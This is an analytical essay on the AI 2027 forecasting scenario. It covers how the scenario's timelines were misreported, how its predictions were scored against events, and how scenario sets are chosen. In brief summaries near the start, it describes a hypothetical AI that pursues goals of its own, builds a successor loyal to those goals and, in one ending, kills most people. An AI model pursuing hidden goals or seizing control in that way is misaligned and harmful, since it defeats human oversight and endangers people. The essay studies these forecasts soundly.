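| Mid-2025 | AI agents can run errands on a computer but often bungle them |
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people alone would |
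| Early 2027 | AI does almost all the coding, and China steals the leading model |
| Late 2027 | OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI has goals of its own, and someone leaks them to the *New York Times* |
| End of 2027 | AI is far better than the best people at every mental task |
| 2028–2029 | Robots build factories that make more robots |
| 2030 | In one ending, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

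The two endings of AI 2027 split when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to carry on. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, and governments and companies come to depend on that successor. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and the design works.

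The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a hopeful ending in which two or three months were not enough to make AI safe, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. They kept two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings share the same story until late 2027, so having two did not convey any uncertainty about the date.

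### Most likely in 2027, but probably later

When work on the scenario began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, the year used in the story. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. By publication in April, Lifland's median was 2031. Astral Codex Ten explained that the team stayed with 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

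The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later wrote in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models* (2025) that the authors had put the chance of powerful AI by 2027 at about 30%, and that Kokotajlo had put it at about 40%. The invented forecast below has a similar shape.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 18% | 33% |
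| 2028 | 14% | 47% |
| 2029 | 10% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| Later | 35% | |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but the median is 2029. Setting a story in 2027 is therefore reasonable, even though there is a 67% chance that the year will end without AGI.

Suppose this forecaster tells one reporter that 2027 is the most likely year and, nine months later, tells another that the median is 2029. Both statements are correct, but a third reporter who compares them will conclude that the forecast has moved two years later, even though no number in the table has changed.

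### Why the likeliest next step gives too early a date

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote another the same way. This method can produce a date that is too early even if every step is a good guess.

Take two steps that must happen in order, such as automating coding and then automating the rest of AI research. Suppose that the time each one takes, t years, is independent of the other and follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1 year. This is a common lopsided curve for waiting times, with density

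f(t) = t × e^(−t).

The curve rises from zero, peaks at t = 1 and then falls slowly. If a writer gives each step its most likely length, the story therefore lasts 1 + 1 = 2 years.

To find the likeliest total, T, add up every way of dividing T between the two steps. If the first takes s years, the second takes T − s, so the density of the total is

g(T) = ∫ s e^(−s) × (T − s) e^(−(T − s)) ds, for s from 0 to T,

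which comes to

g(T) = T³ × e^(−T) / 6.

This peaks where 3T² = T³, at T = 3, so the most likely total is three years, one more than the writer allowed. The median is about 3.7 years, and the chance of finishing both steps within two years is 14%. With five such steps, the writer would allow five years, but the most likely total would be nine. The totals exceed the plan because a step can finish early by no more than its planned length but can overrun by any amount.

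In April 2025, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made the same point without the mathematics. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he compared the scenario to a building plan that assumes nothing will go wrong. He argued that a war over Taiwan or a tariff on AI chips could slow progress more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. He called the story "unrealistically smooth" and expected people to look back on it and "think it was too fast". He wished the authors had predicted this backlash more prominently than in places like a footnote.

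It is hard to tell how much the method affected the date. Lifland said the authors had tried not to choose the most likely event every time, because the story would then have too few surprises, though he thought they should probably have included more of them. The year also had other support, since Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, and two versions of the team's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for AI that could replace the best human programmers.

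### From "somewhat slower" to a delayed doomsday

The press treated 2027 as a forecast from early on. In May 2025, the *New York Times* ran Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

That November, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, and that his own was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario a work of fiction, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. But a median of around 2030 meant that Kokotajlo still thought the chances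 of AGI this decade were close to even.

Some critics demanded a new title or a retraction. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to retract a scenario because its authors now considered it less likely, and said that repeatedly changing its dates would only confuse people. But he thought it fair to ask the authors to state their current median more prominently. On 22 November they added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

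Despite the note, news outlets still treated the year as a deadline. The team released a new forecasting model at the end of the year, and in January the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner ran the same article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer", and TechCentral.ie said he had moved a deadline.

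The business magazine *Inc.* made the plainest mistake. Its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said the expert had predicted that "the end of the world would happen in April 2027". AI kills nobody in April 2027 in either of the scenario's endings. The writer may have confused the date with April 2025, when the scenario came out.

AI Futures Project answered with a list of errors and a record of how its forecasts had changed. These are the two men's median dates for AGI.

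| | April 2025 | July or August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had moved his median by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. These were real revisions, since a median moves later only slowly as time passes without the event. In the invented forecast above, if the chance for each year is spread evenly over its months, reaching the end of 2025 without AGI moves the median from about April 2029 to about July 2029.

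The news reports suggested a much bigger change. The *Guardian* compared the scenario's 2027 date for autonomous coding with a new estimate in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. *Inc.* attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo. But 2027 was the year that Kokotajlo's team had thought most likely, while the new dates came from running the model once with every input at its median value. The inputs were also those of Lifland, the team's more cautious member, because the model's website showed his by default.

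Lifland told AXRP that labels right next to the website's graphs had shown whose figures they were, but that Kokotajlo was better known. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's figures. It called comparing old modes with new medians wrong "but tricky", and admitted that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", so a reporter short of time would have struggled to make the right comparison.

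The team also complained that three outlets had implied it was confident about 2027. The complaint is fair about *Inc.* but harsh on the *Guardian*, which mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

The headlines also left out how the forecast had changed earlier. From his answers on a forecasting website, the team estimates that Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2022 it was 2027. The delay that made the news was small compared with this four-decade shift. Only part of the delay came from slower progress in AI. Lifland's change in July 2025 was partly a response to mistakes in the team's model, some of which outside critics had helped to find.

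### Did the authors invite the mistake?

Eight days after *AI 2027* was published, a reader named Randaly predicted the trouble its title would cause. Randaly (2025) pointed out in *Comments on "AI 2027"* that the authors' median years for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. If those were right, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". Passing a modal year does not strictly falsify a forecast, but Randaly was right that it would look that way.

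The critics have a good case. The title is a subject and a year, and the story proceeds month by month in prose that Scott Alexander rewrote several times to make it more engaging. Such detail tends to make a story seem more probable than it is. The authors stated their goal of "predictive accuracy" on the front page but left their longer median timelines to a footnote. Concluding that they expected AGI in 2027 was an understandable mistake.

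An online critic worried that if nothing dramatic had happened by 2028, people would take AI safety no more seriously than the supposed apocalypse of 2012. Lifland called the concern reasonable and said the team "probably should have done better" at making its uncertainty clear, perhaps by moving the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median forecast changed. Kokotajlo has said that, in hindsight, "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

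On AXRP, Lifland said that the name had helped draw more attention to the date than the team expected. He still thought this was partly good, because many readers came to believe that such AI could arrive soon. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people ought to know about a large chance of upheaval in 2027. That justifies publishing the scenario and even naming the year, but not leaving the medians in a footnote when they could have fit on a single line beside the title.

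### "Effectively proven wrong"

Several officials and commentators declared the warnings mistaken before Kokotajlo's November post. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected a big leap. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) said his main point was that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

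Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), by the economist Tyler Cowen, reproduced and endorsed Sacks's post. Sacks argued that rapid self-improvement should have left one company far ahead, but the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He added that this could change. He did not name *AI 2027*, and his argument came too early to count against its take-off, which does not happen in the scenario until 2027. His evidence did count against the scenario's assumption that one company leads by at least three months, an assumption Harms had also criticised in April.

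Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*). Marcus wrote in a *New York Times* essay that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking and that governments should rethink policies based on it. Yet Marcus expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years. Lifland's median forecast that November was 2035, which falls within that range, so he and Marcus disagreed about the date much less than the essay's readers would have guessed.

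Mowshowitz compared such statements to dismissing a 1906 warning about a great-power war in 1911, or dismissing a warning about Covid in February 2020 because nobody you knew had caught it. The comparison shows that a danger can be real even if it has not arrived yet, but he chose two warnings that came true, so it does not show that the danger described in AI 2027 is real.

Jeffrey Ding, who studies the spread of new technologies, had a better reason for doubt. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he says that since 2017 people around him have been predicting AGI within two years: "It's always two years away from being two years away." But these misses should count against the people who made the predictions, and Kokotajlo was not one of them in 2018, when his median forecast for AGI was 50 years away.

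### The effect on attention to AI risk

Nobody seems to have surveyed people's views of AI risk before and after the January headlines, so the evidence about their effect is indirect. The timing suggests that the misread date did not turn the White House against such warnings. Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. As with the Reagan administration and *Global 2000*, officials who already opposed regulation hardly needed a failed prediction to reject such warnings, though one could be useful to them.

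Their opposition ended within months of the headlines about a delayed doomsday. Platformer reports that by May 2026 the same administration was discussing a formal government review of powerful AI models before their release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to theirs. Officials changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that people could test. It was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a security risk.

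Public interest does not seem to have collapsed. A polling graph that Mowshowitz discussed in November 2025 showed AI rising modestly as an issue for American voters and ranking above climate change and abortion. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was still explaining the risk of extinction to a general audience and listing experts' estimates of its probability. But voters may care about AI because of jobs or data centres, and a news article shows only what its editors thought people would read. Neither the poll nor the article would show whether some readers had stopped trusting the AI Futures Project's dated forecasts while worrying about AI as much as before.

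## How AI 2027 has been scored against events

Early in 2026, while newspapers were reporting that the predicted doomsday had been delayed, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, were checking its details against the events of 2025. In February they concluded that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. In November, after an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic, their team judged that AI was speeding up AI progress by more than it does at that point in the scenario. The 65% and 75% figures are fair but depend on several choices about what to count. The November judgement matters much more if it is right, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for it.

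### A multiplier for the pace of events

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the multiplier for this prediction is roughly a third.

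The multiplier can depend heavily on which observation the grader picks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, was 72% when *AI 2027* was being written. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or a multiplier of 0.19. An early review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, gave the same model 80%, a gain of 8 points, which raises the multiplier to 0.62. It called a score of 82% a month later "remarkably close". The higher scores probably come from runs in which the model made several attempts at each problem and submitted the best.

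A mistake in the team's graph caused a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of coding task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a person. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 forecasting model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. But the team had published a graph with the wrong curve, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

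OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The worst result was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research by helping researchers, which drives the whole second half of the story. Uplift was only 17% of what AI Futures Project had predicted. The team says its starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. It now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had believed it to be at the start of that year.

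The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. For example, if those seven all scored 100% and the other eight averaged 53%, the average of all 15 would be 75%, but if computing were just one of five categories, the average of the categories would be about 62%. Their reason for preferring the lower, less flattering figure seems right. They are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be.

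A multiplier can be turned into a new date. The scenario's take-off, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or about December 2027 to mid-2029, the range that Lifland and Kokotajlo give. Dividing by 0.75 gives about August 2027 to December 2028. After allowing for the slower growth they expected in computing power and staff numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

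Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the rest of the 2025 story qualitatively and thought most of it was on pace. Assistants that could book a trip did appear, though few people used them, and coding agents worked with less supervision. The clearest miss was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. They put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, which supports David Sacks's point from August 2025.

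These grades deserve less weight than the numbers, because the authors graded their own predictions and some were easy. They admitted that one passage, about the written rules that companies train their models to follow, was already true when they published it. Other predictions are hard to grade. The authors expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. The chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", and they could not decide whether this counted against the prediction, since users had provoked some of it.

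### A weak model with a good score

The team had also published a model to support its dates, and a scenario can match events even if the model behind it is poor. In mid-2025 a computational physicist reviewed the model's code and argued that its structure had little support. His most serious objection was to how it extrapolated METR's time horizons.

The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. In one version every later doubling took just as long. In the other, each took 10% less time than the one before, so that the total time for all future doublings, in months, was

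4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45.

In the accelerating version, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The forecasters gave each version a probability of roughly 40%. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, with one saying six weeks of work and another ten years, but this difference hardly matters in the accelerating version.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, steady doubling | Months, accelerating |
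|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| Ten years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Any length at all | No limit | Never | 45 |

The starting time horizon also has little effect on the forecast. An AI that began with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then pass every longer horizon within about a month. A Reddit user ran the team's simulation, which combined both versions, from this starting point, and the median run still produced a superhuman coder by 2035.

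There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must steepen at some point. But this doesn't justify the specific figure of 10%, which the original model treated as certain. Lifland checked the critique for errors, added uncertainty about the 10% in a revised model that June, and agreed to drop one of the team's supporting arguments. The team had treated the shrinking delay between training and releasing models as a sign of faster growth, but a shrinking delay makes growth look faster than it is. Lifland still disagreed about the general method, and the physicist thought most of his objections applied to the revised model too.

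The time horizon's good score does little to settle this. After one year, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 95 minutes and the accelerating version about 115. The two were hard to distinguish using data from 2025, much as World3 runs with very different limits could not be distinguished using decades of growth. By August 2026 the team had become less happy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", partly because people's views about acceleration could lead to "vastly different predictions".

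### Shorter timelines in April and August

The January headlines were out of date within three months. The table shows the two men's median forecasts for what the team calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The newspapers had compared dates for AGI, which is a later milestone.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
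|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) included new models and an improved version of the test, and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Their medians for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier. For Kokotajlo, this reversed more than half of the delay that had made the news.

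In August they said their timelines had shortened only slightly and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had also added a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

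The result depends on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported four times. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

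*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR said the redactions had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

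Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In *AI 2027* the same speed-up comes five months later, in the spring of 2027.

In the story, AI already makes progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, but that figure covers only AI software. METR's figure covers progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power a company uses for training. If software normally provides half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If it provides two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives about the same range but works with 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

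Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at under 4%. If the estimate is correct, it favours a forecaster who had put that chance at 40% over Kokotajlo by more than ten to one. The story written in early 2025 had therefore come closer on this point than a much more careful model built afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

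Lifland and colleagues then asked when AI would be able to replace all of a company's best human researchers. They tried several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Team's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
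| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

After combining these with other evidence, they all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The first row is the least independent because it keeps the equations of a model that had just failed badly. They offered tentative explanations for the failure but could not settle on one.

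### Replies to the November forecast

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggested another cause for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have helped much. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump until late 2025, so it may simply have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This would help explain why METR's estimate shrinks when it includes other companies. It also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are among the parts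 Anthropic removed.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he largely accepted METR's findings at first, but later noticed that METR had ruled out only training compute as the cause of faster progress, not the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast by Greenblatt's model, with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so he expects this increase to matter about as much as AI assistance.

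He also doubts that AI could be helping researchers as much as the estimate requires. Researchers' work is only one input to better software, so doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling their speed. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about tenfold. Anthropic staff had reported a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls, but Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold one would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The figure follows if research speed grows with the square root of staff numbers, because a sevenfold speed-up then equals the effect of having 49 times the staff.

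OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. This conflicts less with the figure of 12 than it seems to, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for either survey to be much help.

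Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from automated research to AI that surpasses experts at everything. Some people expect this step to be slow because AI would need new data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds.

Others agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warned that some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected when it was only possible.

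### The condition on the new forecast

The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August, Lifland and colleagues had made the stricter assumption that development would go as fast as technically feasible. If one company delayed a training run by a few weeks, the November condition would probably still hold, so the team could hardly blame that delay if 2027 passed without automated AI research.

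Lifland and colleagues are calling for a longer pause across the whole industry. If they get it, their forecast for 2027 will go untested.

### What the early verdicts were worth

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes about 2025. In a survey of AI forecasts for that year, respondents expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was only slightly too low on OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overshoot on benchmarks is not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with AI replacing people, which is also a good reason not to read too much into the 65% for *AI 2027*.

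An earlier AI timeline by Cotra erred in the opposite direction. A commenter replying to Lifland and Kokotajlo quoted Scott Alexander's review of it, which found that her estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she expected. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an easy task, on which researchers had already made the easiest gains. She had said she was least certain of this number, but the error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to spoil the whole estimate. *AI 2027* may have a similar weakness, since its predictions about computing power and revenue did well but its estimate of uplift did badly.

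The verdicts of late 2025 were weak evidence for or against the scenario. Gary Marcus announced that it was officially postponed when its take-off was still more than a year away, and five months later Kokotajlo's forecasts were moving earlier again. The reviewer who found the SWE-bench score remarkably close was judging a few months in which almost any forecast of steady progress would have looked good. Even the authors wrote in February 2026 that they would probably not be confident by the end of the year whether the take-off would begin in 2027. In November they thought it likely, mainly because of one assessment of one company. The result of that assessment ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. There is still no data to test the claims that made *AI 2027* famous, which are that AI will surpass the best people at everything by the end of 2027 and may then turn against humans.

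## Choosing the number of scenarios, their probabilities and their dates

Much of the trouble with *AI 2027* came from presenting it as a single story with a year in the title. Official bodies writing about the same few years instead published sets of scenarios and declined to say how likely each one was. Nobody can accuse them of getting a date wrong, but it is also hard to say what evidence would show they were mistaken.

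### One story or several

Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing one concrete story. He said that people read a story to the end, and that superhuman AI feels more real to them in a story than in an abstract argument. Critics can also point to the exact step they don't believe. To make that possible, AI 2027 specifies details such as the AI's goals, though Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have those goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "sticking our necks out" like this would let people judge years later who had been right.

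All this detail makes a story hard to revise. Lifland said the team could easily change the figures for computing power, but not the date of the take-off. Three short scenarios with take-offs in, say, 2027, 2030 and 2036 would have been easier to update and would have shown that the authors were unsure of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands in prize money for the best alternative scenarios, so they wanted a set to exist, but they left the rest of it to other people.

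The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first presented its AI scenarios for 2030 in a 2023 paper that drew on more than 50 experts. GO-Science's updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the team chose the originals. They picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The UK government set these out in full, with the warning "They are not predictions," in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* was published.

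*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar set of scenarios, written for the OECD. It varies only how fast AI improves, while the GO-Science set also varies things like job losses and security. The two sets match roughly as follows.

| AI in 2030 | GO-Science, June 2026 | OECD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About as capable as in late 2025 | None | Progress Stalls |
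| Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Slows |
| As good as most people at most mental tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues |
| As good as people or better at nearly all mental tasks | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates |

GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the future of AI too uncertain. A reader who treats every scenario as equally likely will give the fastest one a 20% chance among GO-Science's five and a 25% chance among Hobbs and colleagues' four. If GO-Science had merged its two slow scenarios, the same reader would have given a take-off a 25% chance instead of 20%, without any new evidence about AI. Writers usually choose scenarios for contrast. The think tank CFG, for example, picked the five in *The future of AI*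 partly because they were thought-provoking. The number of scenarios therefore doesn't show how likely the writers think each one is.

The OECD interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 fell in the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. The fourth chapter gives these expectations, while the executive summary reports only that the experts agreed that none of the four scenarios could be ruled out and had little confidence in their own predictions. Both statements are true, but someone who reads only the summary could easily think that the experts found a plateau as likely as steady progress.

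The GO-Science report also makes judgements about likelihood, in words instead of numbers, so its description of likelihood as "outside the scope" is only partly true. It says that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies are "expected" to go on dominating the most advanced AI. Including these judgements is sensible, since a government department with no view of the next four years would be of little help.

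One of the OECD's scenarios, Progress Stalls, has already failed. It assumes that AI in 2030 will be at about the level it had reached in October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since that month, which rules the scenario out. Because Hobbs and colleagues gave it no probability, nobody can say whether its failure should count against them. Their scenarios also range from a plateau to superintelligence, so almost anything AI could do in 2030 would fit somewhere in the set.

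Policymakers may also find the same range of futures in two documents that are not independent of each other. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the organisation's scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio was also one of the nine experts, and Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writers for their input.

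The little press coverage that these sets received was accurate. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) ran on a trade website for civil servants, and Pathak's column *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030* (2026) ran in a regional newspaper. Neither headline presents a scenario as a forecast. GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios, but the readers are mostly people who read them for work. *AI 2027*, by contrast, reached the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the US Vice President.

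For the general public, one detailed story is probably worth its drawbacks, as long as the authors say alongside it how likely they think it is and what a slower version would look like. Civil servants testing a policy need a set of contrasting scenarios, but they would also benefit from knowing which ones the experts expected.

### The argument of 2001

Climate scientists had argued long before about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published forty emissions scenarios without probabilities, and the next year it projected that they would lead to between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge how seriously to take the top of that range without knowing how likely it was. He argued that if experts refused to estimate the probabilities, less knowledgeable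 people would guess them.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions also depend on choices that people have not yet made. They feared that people would mistake expert opinion for knowledge if it was expressed as a probability, and would ignore the rest of the range.

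Events have mostly supported Schneider's worry about guessing. Even specialists guessed when they called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The objection about human choices is also weaker than it looks, because a forecaster can make a forecast conditional on a choice, as the bridge engineer did with the lorries.

Grübler and Nakicenovic had a better point about repetition. GO-Science makes a version of it, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown. But officials still have to decide what to spend. In an invented example, a department can pay £1 million now for a safeguard that would prevent a £20 million loss if AI took off. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. Calling a take-off "plausible" doesn't help the department decide, because the word could mean 1% or 40%. If one expert says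 10% and another says 40%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because both figures are above 5%. A rough range would be enough, and experts can often give one even when they would be right to refuse a precise number.

### Fan charts at the Bank of England

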